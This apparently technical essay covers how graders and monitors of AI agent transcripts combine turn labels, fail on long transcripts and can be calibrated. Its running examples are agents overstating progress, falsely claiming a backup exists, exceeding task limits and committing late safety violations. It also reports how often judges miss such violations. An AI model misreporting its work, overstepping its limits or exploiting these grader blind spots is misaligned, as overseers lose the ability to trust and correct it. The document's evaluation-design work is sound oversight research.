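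This reasoning doesn't settle the migration run, because Harel and Porat add up doubts about whether an offence took place. In that run, the grader has no doubt that the agent overstated its progress eight times, and the question is whether eight mild wrongs amount to a serious one. Criminal law handles some such cases by defining a new offence, like stalking, which can consist of acts that would not be crimes individually. An evaluator who wants the migration run to fail on these grounds likewise has to write the pattern into the rubric, for instance as "four or more overstatements in one run".

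## Turn labels combined versus verdicts on the whole transcript

When several graders label the turns of the same transcript, the evaluator has to combine labels across both graders and turns, and the order of these two steps can reverse the verdict.

Suppose a transcript has three borderline turns and fails if it contains any flagged turn. Three graders each flag a different one.

| | Turn 4 | Turn 9 | Turn 15 | Verdict |
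|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | Flag | No flag | No flag | Fail |
| Grader B | No flag | Flag | No flag | Fail |
| Grader C | No flag | No flag | Flag | Fail |
| Majority | No flag | No flag | No flag | Fail |

If the evaluator takes the majority label on each turn and then applies the rule, the transcript passes, because no turn has more than one flag. If each grader applies the rule first and the evaluator then counts their verdicts, the transcript fails unanimously.

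Under the "any flag" rule, voting turn by turn is never stricter than voting on verdicts. If a majority of graders flag the same turn, each of them also fails the transcript, so it fails the vote on verdicts too.

The conflict can be common. In the noisy regrading of the migration run, each of the eight overstatements had a 20% chance of a flag. With three independent graders, the transcript fails this often:

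| Flags required | Majority on each turn, then the rule | Rule for each grader, then majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 93% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |

With one flag required, the two procedures disagree about a third of the time.

Graders sometimes agree about what an agent did wrong but flag different turns. If an agent falsely claims at turn 4 that a backup exists, relies on the claim at turn 9 and repeats it at turn 15, three graders may each flag a different one of those turns. Majority voting by turn then clears all three turns, even though every grader found the same falsehood. An evaluator can prevent this by grouping flags by event before counting them, much as AgentDecept assigns one type of deception to each misleading event. If the three flags concern unrelated doubts, the graders don't agree on any of them, and clearing all three turns is easier to defend.

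### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars know this problem, in courts with several judges, as the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) traces the standard example to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. In the example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a vote on the points makes the defendant liable. But two of the three judges individually find the defendant not liable, because each of them rejects one point.

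The same conflict as in the court case arises when a transcript fails only if at least two turns are flagged. Suppose grader A flags turns 4 and 9, B flags only turn 4, and C flags only turn 9. A majority flags each of the two turns, so the transcript fails when votes are counted by turn. But only A's own verdict is a fail, so it passes when the graders vote on the whole transcript. Voting by turn can therefore be stricter under this rule, which is not possible under the "any flag" rule.

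Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, explains that a court must justify its verdict with reasons, and that much of the legal literature is about when judges should vote on the reasons and when on the verdict. Evaluators face a similar choice between labeling turns and judging the whole transcript. A developer needs to know which turn was wrong, but a verdict alone is enough to send a transcript for review.

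In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. When a group votes on two or more separate points and on a conclusion that depends on them, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of a grading panel |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of labels and verdicts, provided each grader is consistent |
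| Anonymity | Swapping two graders' answers doesn't change the result |
| Systematicity | The result on each question depends only on the votes on that question, and the same votes give the same result on every question |
| Collective rationality | The panel's result answers every question, and its answers are consistent with one another |

Combining turn labels first gives up systematicity. The panel votes on the turns, but the verdict is calculated from those results, so the judges' own verdicts have no effect, even if all three would fail the transcript. Voting only on verdicts gives up the completeness that collective rationality requires, because the panel has no official label for any turn. If the evaluator publishes majority labels beside the majority verdict, every question has an answer, but the labels can contradict the verdict.

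An evaluator could instead give up anonymity by treating one senior grader's labels as final, or give up universal domain by requiring graders to discuss a transcript until their labels no longer conflict. Slavkovik observes that people outside courts often prefer to talk until they reach a consensus, though not necessarily by fair means. Slavkovik also takes impossibility results as evidence that there are too many ways to aggregate, not that aggregation is impossible.

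Grandi proves which consistency requirements are safe for majority voting. They are those that can be written entirely as either-or statements with at most two parts. The "any flag" rule contains two requirements, and only one of them is safe:

- If a turn has a flag, the transcript fails. For turn 4, this means "turn 4 has no flag, or the transcript fails", which has two parts.
- If the transcript fails, some turn has a flag. With three turns, this means "the transcript passes, or turn 4 has a flag, or turn 9 has one, or turn 15 has one", which has four parts.

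An evaluator who drops the second requirement can take majorities on both turns and verdicts without contradiction. This makes sense for transcripts like the one with five lookups about one woman, where the harm lies in the combination. It works less well in the three-grader example, because each grader had a particular turn in mind, and the developer would receive a failing verdict with no turn to examine.

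### Which order makes fewer mistakes?

The theorem does not cover accuracy. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, assume that each point has a true answer and compare the procedures on that basis. In their model, each committee member judges each of two points correctly with the same probability, called competence, and all judgments are independent.

To apply their model to grading, let the two points be "turn 1 is clean" and "turn 2 is clean", so that the transcript is clean only if both are true. Alabert and Farré also introduce an intermediate rule, which they call path by path. In grading terms, the transcript passes if the graders who find both turns clean outnumber those who flag turn 1 and also outnumber those who flag turn 2. With 11 graders and a competence of 0.75, the error rates are:

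| Procedure | Clean transcripts that fail | Transcripts with one bad turn that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each turn | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Path by path | 22.2% | 1.05% |
| Majority of verdicts | 33.5% | 0.8% |

Voting on verdicts misses fewer bad transcripts but fails five times as many clean ones. In their model, if the two error rates matter equally, voting on each turn is provably best for every odd committee size from three up and every competence above one half.

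The answer can change if the two error rates are weighted unequally. In this example, voting on verdicts beats voting on turns only if the rate of missed bad transcripts counts at least about 11 times as much as the rate of failed clean ones. That threshold is about 2.5 at a competence of 0.6 and about 64 at 0.9. These weights apply to rates, so the evaluator also has to account for how common bad transcripts are. If one transcript in ten is bad, a factor of 11 means that missing one bad transcript must count about 97 times as much as failing one clean transcript.

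Going path by path is of little use to small panels because, with three or five graders, it always gives the same result as voting on verdicts.

Alabert and Farré also discuss List's result that if both points are true and competence is below √0.5, or about 0.71, a majority of a very large committee will almost certainly reject the conclusion. Each member has to get both points right to accept it, and below that level fewer than half do. For a transcript with *n* clean turns, the corresponding level is 0.5^(1/*n*), which is 98.6% for 50 turns. If each grader's per-turn false-flag rate is above 1.4%, adding independent graders to a vote on verdicts therefore makes a clean 50-turn transcript more likely to fail.

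The next table extends the comparison to a 50-turn transcript under the "any flag" rule. Three independent graders each wrongly flag 2% of clean turns and catch 80% of bad ones.

| Transcript | One grader fails it | Majority on each turn fails it | Majority of verdicts fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns clean | 64% | 6% | 70% |
| One bad turn | 93% | 90% | 98% |

With 11 graders, voting on whole-transcript verdicts would fail 83% of clean transcripts. Voting on each turn does much better because two graders rarely make the same mistake on the same turn. Many of the failures in the last column also happen for the wrong reason, since a grader can miss the bad turn and still fail the transcript by wrongly flagging a clean turn.

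Real graders share some errors, which narrows the gap between the two procedures. If all three graders always gave identical labels, both procedures would reproduce one grader's result, and the clean transcript would fail 64% of the time. The model also assumes that each turn has a true answer, which is least certain for borderline turns, where the rubric may not determine one.

### A single judge against checks on each action

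A whole-transcript judge like Petri's combines the turns internally. The best test of this method would have the same model judge the same transcripts with the same rubric, once turn by turn and once whole, and compare both results with human verdicts, but the available comparisons are less direct.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole-transcript judge with a pipeline that also uses fixed rules. Its benchmark has 300 agent tasks, 86 of which have rules forbidding certain actions (125 rules in total). A program checks the rules against the agent's tool calls and the logs of the services it used. A single violation sets the safety score to zero, and because the rest of the score is multiplied by the safety score, the agent gets zero for the whole attempt.

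This is an "any flag" rule with a veto. It can work on long runs because a program that checks for exact tool-call parameters makes few random mistakes. A badly written check could still flag acceptable conduct, but it would do so every time, which makes the fault easier to find.

The whole-transcript judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full conversation, every tool call and the grader's complete source code, which contained the rules, in one call. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the pipeline found (44%). It also missed 15 of 118 robustness issues (13%), which concern how an agent recovers when a tool fails. Ye and colleagues suggest that it missed a smaller share of these because they often leave visible error codes in the conversation.

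When Ye and colleagues added the full service logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms, so missing evidence doesn't explain the safety result. They report that the judge couldn't reliably apply the matching rule from text and sometimes rationalised the agent's actions.

The comparison supports using a program wherever the rubric can name a forbidden action precisely. It is much weaker evidence for having a language model grade each turn, because it compared the whole-transcript judge with a program. The 44% figure is also imprecise (95% interval roughly 28% to 63%) and counts only violations the pipeline found. Ye and colleagues call the judge "trajectory-opaque", a term they otherwise use for grading that looks only at an agent's output. This judge read every step, so its misses reflect a weakness of reading a transcript in one pass.

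### Long transcripts and late violations

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-transcript judging on 1,171 pairs of agent transcripts. The transcripts in each pair record attempts at the same task with the same tools, and the judge picks the better one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Language-model judges compared each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first transcript.

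The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy across seven groups of tasks. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compare pairs. Wang and colleagues think this is because these judges must read two transcripts at once.

The result for the longest inputs probably comes from only a few cases. The longest transcript in the reported statistics has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must be two transcripts read together. Even in the group with the longest average transcript, a pair averages only about 13,000 tokens.

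Wang and colleagues also found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a transcript if it followed a series of harmless, successful turns. They call this "compliance inertia" but don't report how often it happened. In one test conversation of this kind, after a long stretch of ordinary troubleshooting, the user asks for a script that disables a badge check on a set of kiosks and admits that nobody has filed the change request. A judge that has just read dozens of useful replies may treat a script as another useful reply.

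Their safety rubric scores a transcript by its worst outcome, the maximum on a harm scale. A judge that excuses a late violation acts more as though it averaged the turns. Labeling each turn separately would prevent good conduct from offsetting the violation, as long as earlier turns don't make the grader more lenient towards the last one.

On the 51 safety pairs, accuracy ranged from 40.7% for Qwen3-30B to 84.8% for GPT-5. Small differences between judges mean little with so few pairs, but this one is large. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the length of the transcript.

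Whole-transcript judges made other mistakes that turn-by-turn grading wouldn't necessarily fix. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. A grader who saw each turn without the earlier ones would miss the change too. Some judges also preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly.

### When more turns help

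Accuracy did not fall steadily with the number of turns. Wang and colleagues report these figures for language-model judges and for scalar reward models, which read one transcript at a time and return a single number:

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

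The language-model judges did better on the longest transcripts than on the shortest. Both kinds of judge were most accurate at 16 to 20 turns.

The mix of tasks could produce this pattern. Transcripts that test whether an agent should use a tool at all have 2.2 turns on average, while the hardest planning tasks have 20.9. The shortest and longest rows therefore differ in the kind of judgement required as well as in length. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator would have to keep the task and the misconduct fixed and add uneventful turns.

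Extra turns may also help a grader answer some questions and make others harder. Each new turn can supply evidence of what a user or an agent is trying to achieve, as with the five lookups, but a grader looking for one forbidden tool call just has more to search. The effect also depends on the range of lengths compared. Going from three turns to ten may supply missing context without adding much to read, while going from 10,000 tokens to 40,000 may make that context harder to find. A study of short dialogues and a study of long agent runs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about length and both be right.

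*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on questions that depend on a whole run. Its benchmark tests whether coding agents stay within the limits of a task. To check their AI judges, the team had three people label 200 runs on four yes-or-no questions and used the majority answer as the reference.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
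| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it change the environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The figures are raw agreement with the human majority, which can overstate a judge's accuracy when violations are rare. All three judges did much worse on the instruction-following question than on their best other question. Do and colleagues attribute this to having to track every action across a long log and work out whether the combined outcome meets the task's requirements.

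That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A judge also has to search the whole log to decide whether an agent read the right files, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 96.5% agreement on that question, but it had a list of the files to look for. The difficulty may come from reasoning about a cumulative outcome without such a list, rather than from length alone. People may also disagree more about whether an agent followed instructions. Comparing agreement on short and long logs would help to separate these explanations.

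If the list is what helps, an evaluator can still read the whole transcript but split the judgment into steps. AgentDecept does this by having a model extract claims and tool results before it judges them.

Do and colleagues answer several other questions by comparing the files before and after the run. Their check for unrequested files ignores temporary ones that the agent removes before it finishes. A turn-by-turn grader might flag the creation of such a file even though it doesn't appear in the final comparison. The final state is probably the better guide to clutter, but it would not show the harm if an agent copied a secret into a temporary file, uploaded the file and then deleted it.

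### Panels, medians and ties

For an odd number of graders, applying a cut-off to the median score is the same as a majority vote. The median reaches a cut-off of 0.7 exactly when more than half of the scores do. The mean differs because one extreme score can decide the result.

Suppose three graders usually give a turn 0.6, but each has a 2% chance of misreading it and giving 1.0. One misreading raises the mean to 0.73, above the cut-off, so the mean falsely flags the turn in 5.9% of cases. The median exceeds the cut-off only if at least two graders misread the turn, which happens in 0.1% of cases. With ordinary noise of 0.1 and no misreadings, the mean is better because it falsely flags the turn 4.2% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the median.

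The median can also hide a serious warning. If two graders give a transcript 5 out of 5 for safety and one gives it 1, the median is 5. The lone grader may have misread something or been the only one to notice a violation. Wang and colleagues dealt with this when they built their benchmark. Their panel took the median of three scores and the majority of the diagnostic tags, but a case went to an extra review if the scores differed by two points or more, critical tags conflicted, or candidates tied. They discarded cases that were still ambiguous.

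Discarding cases makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable answers. An evaluator who has to give every transcript a verdict can't discard any, and a judge's accuracy on the remaining cases will probably overstate its accuracy on borderline ones. The benchmark's list of models also includes only two for judging. If one model supplied two of the three votes, it could outvote the other by making the same mistake twice.

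A panel with an even number of graders needs a rule for ties. If ties pass, a panel of two fails a transcript only if both graders do. If ties fail, one grader is enough, which is called taking the union of their findings. Suppose each grader independently fails 10% of clean transcripts and 80% of bad ones, and a human reviewer who breaks ties would fail 5% of clean ones and 90% of bad ones.

| Panel | Clean transcripts that fail | Bad transcripts that fail |
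|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 80% |
| Two graders, ties pass | 1% | 64% |
| Two graders, ties fail | 19% | 96% |
| Two graders, a human breaks ties | 1.9% | 93% |
| Three graders, majority | 2.8% | 90% |

Letting ties pass cuts false failures by a factor of ten, but the panel then misses more than a third of bad transcripts. Having a human break ties keeps both kinds of error low, but the human has to read 18% of the clean transcripts and 32% of the bad ones. Mistakes that both graders make still go uncorrected, because the reviewer sees only the transcripts on which they disagree. To avoid anchoring, reviewers should read the transcript before they see the votes.

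The tie rule has to state whether it applies to turns or to verdicts. Suppose two graders each flag a different turn, so the vote on each of those turns is tied one to one. Under "ties pass", a panel that votes by turn clears both turns and passes the transcript. A panel that votes on verdicts has no tie to break, because both graders fail the transcript.

A union is most useful when its members examine different evidence and at least one of them rarely raises a false alarm. If a judge fails 10% of clean transcripts and a rule-based program fails 0.1%, their union fails 10.1%, almost the same as the judge alone. In Ye and colleagues' test, adding the program's findings to the judge's would have recovered all 12 missed safety violations, but only because the test also used those findings as its standard of comparison. Adding another language model that reads the same transcript would be a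 worse choice, because its independent false alarms would nearly double the total and it might miss the same violations as the first judge.

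## Calibration checks for graders and cut-offs

Graders can agree on every transcript and still apply the wrong standard. An evaluator can detect this only by comparing their scores with an outside reference, such as a set of turns whose labels careful people have agreed on.

A grader is calibrated if its scores mean what the evaluator takes them to mean. If the scores are probabilities, about 30% of the turns scored 0.3 should be deceptive. If the scores are severities, the turns that a reference panel rates 0.5 should get an average score of 0.5 from the grader. A cut-off is calibrated if it achieves stated error rates, for example by failing at most 5% of clean transcripts like the ones under test and catching a stated share of the bad ones.

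Calibration is separate from the ability to tell bad turns from good ones. If 2% of turns are deceptive, a grader that gives every turn a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding them. A grader can also rank turns perfectly and be badly calibrated. Suppose five turns have reference severities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and a grader scores each one 0.2 too high. The order is right, but if turns scoring 0.7 or above are flagged, the grader flags three turns instead of one.

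### Good ranking on the wrong scale

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured both properties in 16 AI judges. An editing model inserted failures, such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. Each judge scored 2,904 transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). Apollo compared the scores with reference severities using rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings match, and average absolute error, which measures how far the scores are from the reference values.

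Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the transcripts best, with a correlation of 0.90, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, about 0.9 points. Such differences can affect a label, as two of Apollo's examples show. In one, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline. In the other, an agent committed a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
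|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 7, Claude Opus 4.8 passes both transcripts and GPT-5.5 flags both. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the two correctly, so lowering its cut-off to 5 would fix its labels here. No cut-off can separate the two transcripts for GPT-5.5.

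One cut-off per judge may not be enough either. A single judge's average error differed by up to about 0.9 points between types of failure. Nearly every judge had smaller errors on deletions than on most other failures, and most had their largest errors on violations of instructions. A judge calibrated on deletions may therefore still be miscalibrated for violations of instructions.

The references came from a longer pipeline of language models that had information about which failure had been inserted. Apollo's staff checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the pipeline in 99. Even so, a judge may score well because it shares the pipeline's biases. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 correlated with each other at 0.93, more closely than any judge did with the reference.

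### Six checks in working order

An evaluator can run the checks in the order below. Each one misses something that another can find.

| Check | Drift it can catch | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade reference turns in every batch | A standard that moves over time | A standard that moves along a transcript |
| Grade clean transcripts of matched length | False flags that build up with length | A grader that has become too lenient |
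| Map scores to observed frequencies | A constant shift or stretch of the scale | Any shift after the evaluator fits the map |
| Test a frozen grader on unseen tasks | A standard that changes with the task | Changes in a later version of the grader |
| Send cases near the cut-off to a person | Label flips from noise and small shifts | Confident mistakes |
| Report how often verdicts change | Dependence on the run, cut-off or aggregation rule | A bias that all the versions share |

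### Reference turns in every batch

To build a reference set, two or more people label turns independently, discuss their disagreements, and record each agreed label with a reason. Like probe turns, reference turns need the context that their labels depend on, and most should lie near the cut-off. The evaluator mixes the reference turns unmarked into every batch and rotates them if the graders are people, who might recognise them.

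The direction of label changes matters more than their number. Suppose a new version of a judge regrades 100 reference turns and 15 labels change. If eight turns gain a flag and seven lose one, noise could explain the result. If twelve gain a flag and three lose one, the standard has probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3.5% of the time. The two versions agree on 85% of turns in both cases, so the agreement rate alone can't be used to detect the shift.

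One person's labels are a weak reference for checking a grader. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people look for defects in 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in nine, and they agreed on eight of these. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. If the second annotator's labels had been the reference, at least six real defects found by the first would have counted as false flags.

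Reference turns that stand alone can't show whether the standard changes within a transcript. For that, the evaluator needs probe turns at several positions.

An evaluator might also put a scored example into the judge's prompt to set the scale. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers and should give the best one the highest score. When the judge scored each answer once, it was right 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. When it scored each answer eight times, it was right 81.5% of the time without an example and 81.7% with a bad one.

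Those results provide little evidence about calibration, because a judge can pick the best answer on any scale. The example's score also came from a single reading by the judge model, so an evaluator with human-agreed scores might see a larger benefit. An example from another category helped as much as one from the same category when both were good answers. A one-sentence criterion for each category helped more, adding 3.0 points with one reading and 2.1 with eight. The evaluator should remove any examples used in the prompt from the reference set, because the judge has already seen their scores.

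### Clean transcripts of matched length

Even if the turn scores are calibrated, the verdict on the whole transcript may not be, because false flags accumulate over many turns. To set the transcript cut-off, the evaluator runs the full grading procedure on transcripts that people have checked and found clean, then looks at the combined scores.

With *n* clean transcripts and a tolerated false-failure rate α, the evaluator can choose the lowest cut-off at which

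(1 + clean transcripts failed) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This is the reasoning behind ToolChain-CRC's threshold, applied to clean runs instead of failed ones. With 99 clean transcripts and a limit of 5%, at most four may fail. With fewer than 19 clean transcripts, no cut-off meets the limit, even if they all pass. The limit holds on average over repeated calibrations, but for one set of 99, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

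The guarantee also requires new clean transcripts to resemble the old ones, and they are most likely to differ in length. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of clean turns independently, then failing fewer than 5% of clean transcripts requires a cut-off of three flags for a 20-turn transcript, four for 50 turns and eight for 200. The clean transcripts should also include setbacks that the agent reported honestly, because uneventful runs would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

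A matched comparison also helps explain a rising failure rate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store memories across many tasks. When an email agent worked through one mailbox from Enron, violations accumulated whether or not it had a memory, so the emails explained part of the rise. To isolate the effect of memory, they gave the same model the same request with and without stored memories. They attributed an unsafe response to memory only if the model responded safely without the memories and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

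Clean transcripts test only for false failures, so a grader that passes everything would get a perfect score on them. The evaluator also needs transcripts known to be bad, and should run them through the whole system, including the step that produces the final verdict. The food-ordering agent had an automated gate that failed none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The fault lay mostly outside the judge, because the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and fixed assertions, and never used the judge's scores. In a later check, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations.

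The opposite mistake is to set a cut-off to avoid missed cases without considering false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts, before the agent replies, whether the memories it has retrieved will lead to a violation. The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in a medical-office scenario and 98.4% in a university registrar's office. Its F1 scores were 0.692 and 0.573, which imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct.

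Precision would fall further where violations are rarer. If violations made up 30% of the medical test cases, then with the same error rates, only about 8% of alarms would be correct in a setting where violations made up 3%. This could be acceptable for choosing what a person reads next, but not for reaching an adverse verdict.

### Mapping scores to observed frequencies

If a judge's scores are wrong in a consistent way, the evaluator can correct them without changing the judge. The evaluator groups reference turns by the judge's score, counts the turns in each group that people labelled deceptive, and fits a curve through the results. The counts below are invented.

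| Judge's score | Reference turns | Labelled deceptive | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 110 | 55% |

For a rule that flags single turns, the map doesn't change which turns are flagged if the cut-off moves with it, since a cut-off of 0.8 on the old scale is the same as 0.55 on the new one. But the map matters a great deal for rules that combine probabilities. If eight independent turns each score 0.4 and the evaluator treats those scores as probabilities, the chance of at least one deceptive turn is 98%. After each score is mapped to 6%, the chance is 39%.

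*MELISSA*, a framework for grading long interactions, offers evidence that such corrections can help. It splits a conversation into parts and learns each judge's bias from human scores, without retraining the judge. On 100 technical interviews conducted by AI, bias correction alone reduced the error by more than 50%. *MELISSA* concludes that language models have more trouble using the rating scale than telling good interviews from bad ones.

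A simple model shows how strong that result is. If a judge has an average bias *b* and its remaining errors have a standard deviation *s*, its root-mean-square error is √(*b*² + *s*²), and removing the bias reduces this to *s*. Removing a constant bias therefore halves the error only if *b* is at least 1.7 times *s*. Repeated grading could not halve the error in that case, because it reduces only the random part.

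MELISSA also found that a corrected GPT-4o-mini did better than an uncorrected Claude 3.5. That comparison favours GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, since correction might have helped Claude 3.5 as well. An optional step in which a model audited the scores had mixed results and sometimes made well-calibrated scores worse. Scoring the interviews is also a more uniform task than finding rare deception in agent runs.

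A calibration curve that keeps scores in order can't fix bad ranking, and its probabilities will be wrong if deception becomes more or less common. Suppose half of the reference turns are deceptive, because the evaluator collected many bad examples, and 70% of the turns that score 0.7 are deceptive. In real transcripts, perhaps only 2% of turns are deceptive. If the judge scores deceptive turns the same way in both sets, and honest turns too, we multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 4.5% for a score of 0.7. The original curve would still give 70%, more than 15 times as high.

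### Correcting an overall rate for known errors

Sometimes an evaluator needs only the share of bad transcripts in a large set. Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that the grader fails, and specificity is the share of clean ones that it passes. If θ is the true share of bad transcripts, the grader will fail a share

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to find the true rate:

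θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 fails 12% of transcripts, the corrected failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. At that rate, the grader would correctly fail about 7.5% of all transcripts and wrongly fail about 4.5%, which adds up to the observed 12%.

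The correction adjusts the overall rate, but it doesn't show which transcripts are bad or change any individual verdict. In this example, a failed transcript still has about a 62% chance of being bad.

A simpler correction adds the average difference between human and AI labels in the reference set to the observed failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this gives the wrong rate when bad cases are more or less common in the reference set than in the test set. If half of the reference transcripts are bad, the same grader fails 42.5% of them, which is 7.5 points too low. Adding 7.5 points to the observed 12% would give 19.5%, more than double the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 9.3%, because it uses the error rates on bad and clean transcripts separately.

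The evaluator has to estimate those error rates, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 graded transcripts and 200 references split evenly between bad and clean, the 95% interval around 9.3% is roughly ±5.9 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because most transcripts are clean. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the references. Here it gives about 3.7 clean references for each bad one, which narrows the interval to about ±5.1 points.

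Ignoring the judge and having people label 200 randomly chosen transcripts would give an uncertainty of ±4.0 points. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that none improved on using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve on them. The correction is more worthwhile if an evaluator can reuse one reference set for many batches. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing it across models is valid only if the judge has the same error rates for all of them.

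The formula also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.7, the denominator is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points. If the grader fails no transcripts, as with the food-ordering gate, the corrected rate is zero or negative however many of them are bad.

Sensitivity and the observed rate must also refer to the same unit. Zhang, Wang and Lei illustrate the correction with an observed rate of 10% and a sensitivity of about 0.2, which implies a true rate of 50%, assuming no false alarms. They warn that the result is only indicative because their sensitivity came from recurring patterns of defects, not single turns. An evaluator who measures sensitivity on turns can't use it to correct a rate of failed transcripts.

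### Why a change in length breaks the correction

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors on new transcripts at the same rates as on the references. In every row of the table below, 9.3% of transcripts are bad, and the evaluator uses a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, which came from 20-turn references.

| Transcripts under test | True sensitivity | True specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
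|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 0.80 | 0.95 | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| 50 turns, more false flags | 0.80 | 0.88 | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| 50 turns, more missed cases | 0.50 | 0.95 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

In the second row, specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.88 (0.95 to the power of 50/20), as it would under an "any flag" rule if false flags were independent. The third row describes a whole-transcript judge that misses more in longer transcripts. Taking smaller steps would make an agent appear almost twice as dishonest under the "any flag" rule, but little more than half as dishonest under the whole-transcript judge.

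To avoid this, the evaluator can estimate error rates separately for short, medium and long transcripts, correct each group's result, and then average the results, weighted by group size. Lee and colleagues note that response length, among other factors, may influence a judge, and they allow for it in an extension of their method. Each group needs its own reference set, however, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 references per condition were too few for a precise corrected rate.

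Other differences can have the same effect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The references contained no pairs of two human-written comments, so the results for those pairs assume that the same rates apply, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

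### A frozen grader on unseen tasks

When an evaluator tries many prompts and models on one reference set, the grader that fits the set best will do so partly by luck. A fair test requires choosing the grader using some tasks, then measuring it unchanged on others.

In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) reran simulated service conversations, such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud, in which the agent had followed a set procedure. From a chosen turn onwards, they gave the agent an instruction that made it depart from the procedure, for example by skipping steps or pursuing a different goal. This gives each altered conversation a known onset turn, which ordinary transcripts lack.

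They compared 13 versions of AI judges with human labels on three tasks and tested the chosen one on two others. The best performer on the first three was Gemma4-31B, but they excluded it because it had also generated the conversations. They chose Qwen3.6-35B instead. On 25 held-out conversations that several people had judged, it agreed with each person about as well as people agreed with one another:

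| Question | Measure | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent carry out the added instruction? | AC1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| How well did it follow the procedure? | Alpha | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| At which turn did the departure begin? | Alpha | 0.82 | 0.89 |

These differences are uncertain because there were so few conversations. The 95% interval for the 0.59 runs from 0.28 to 0.86, so Burdisso and colleagues don't claim that the judge did better than people.

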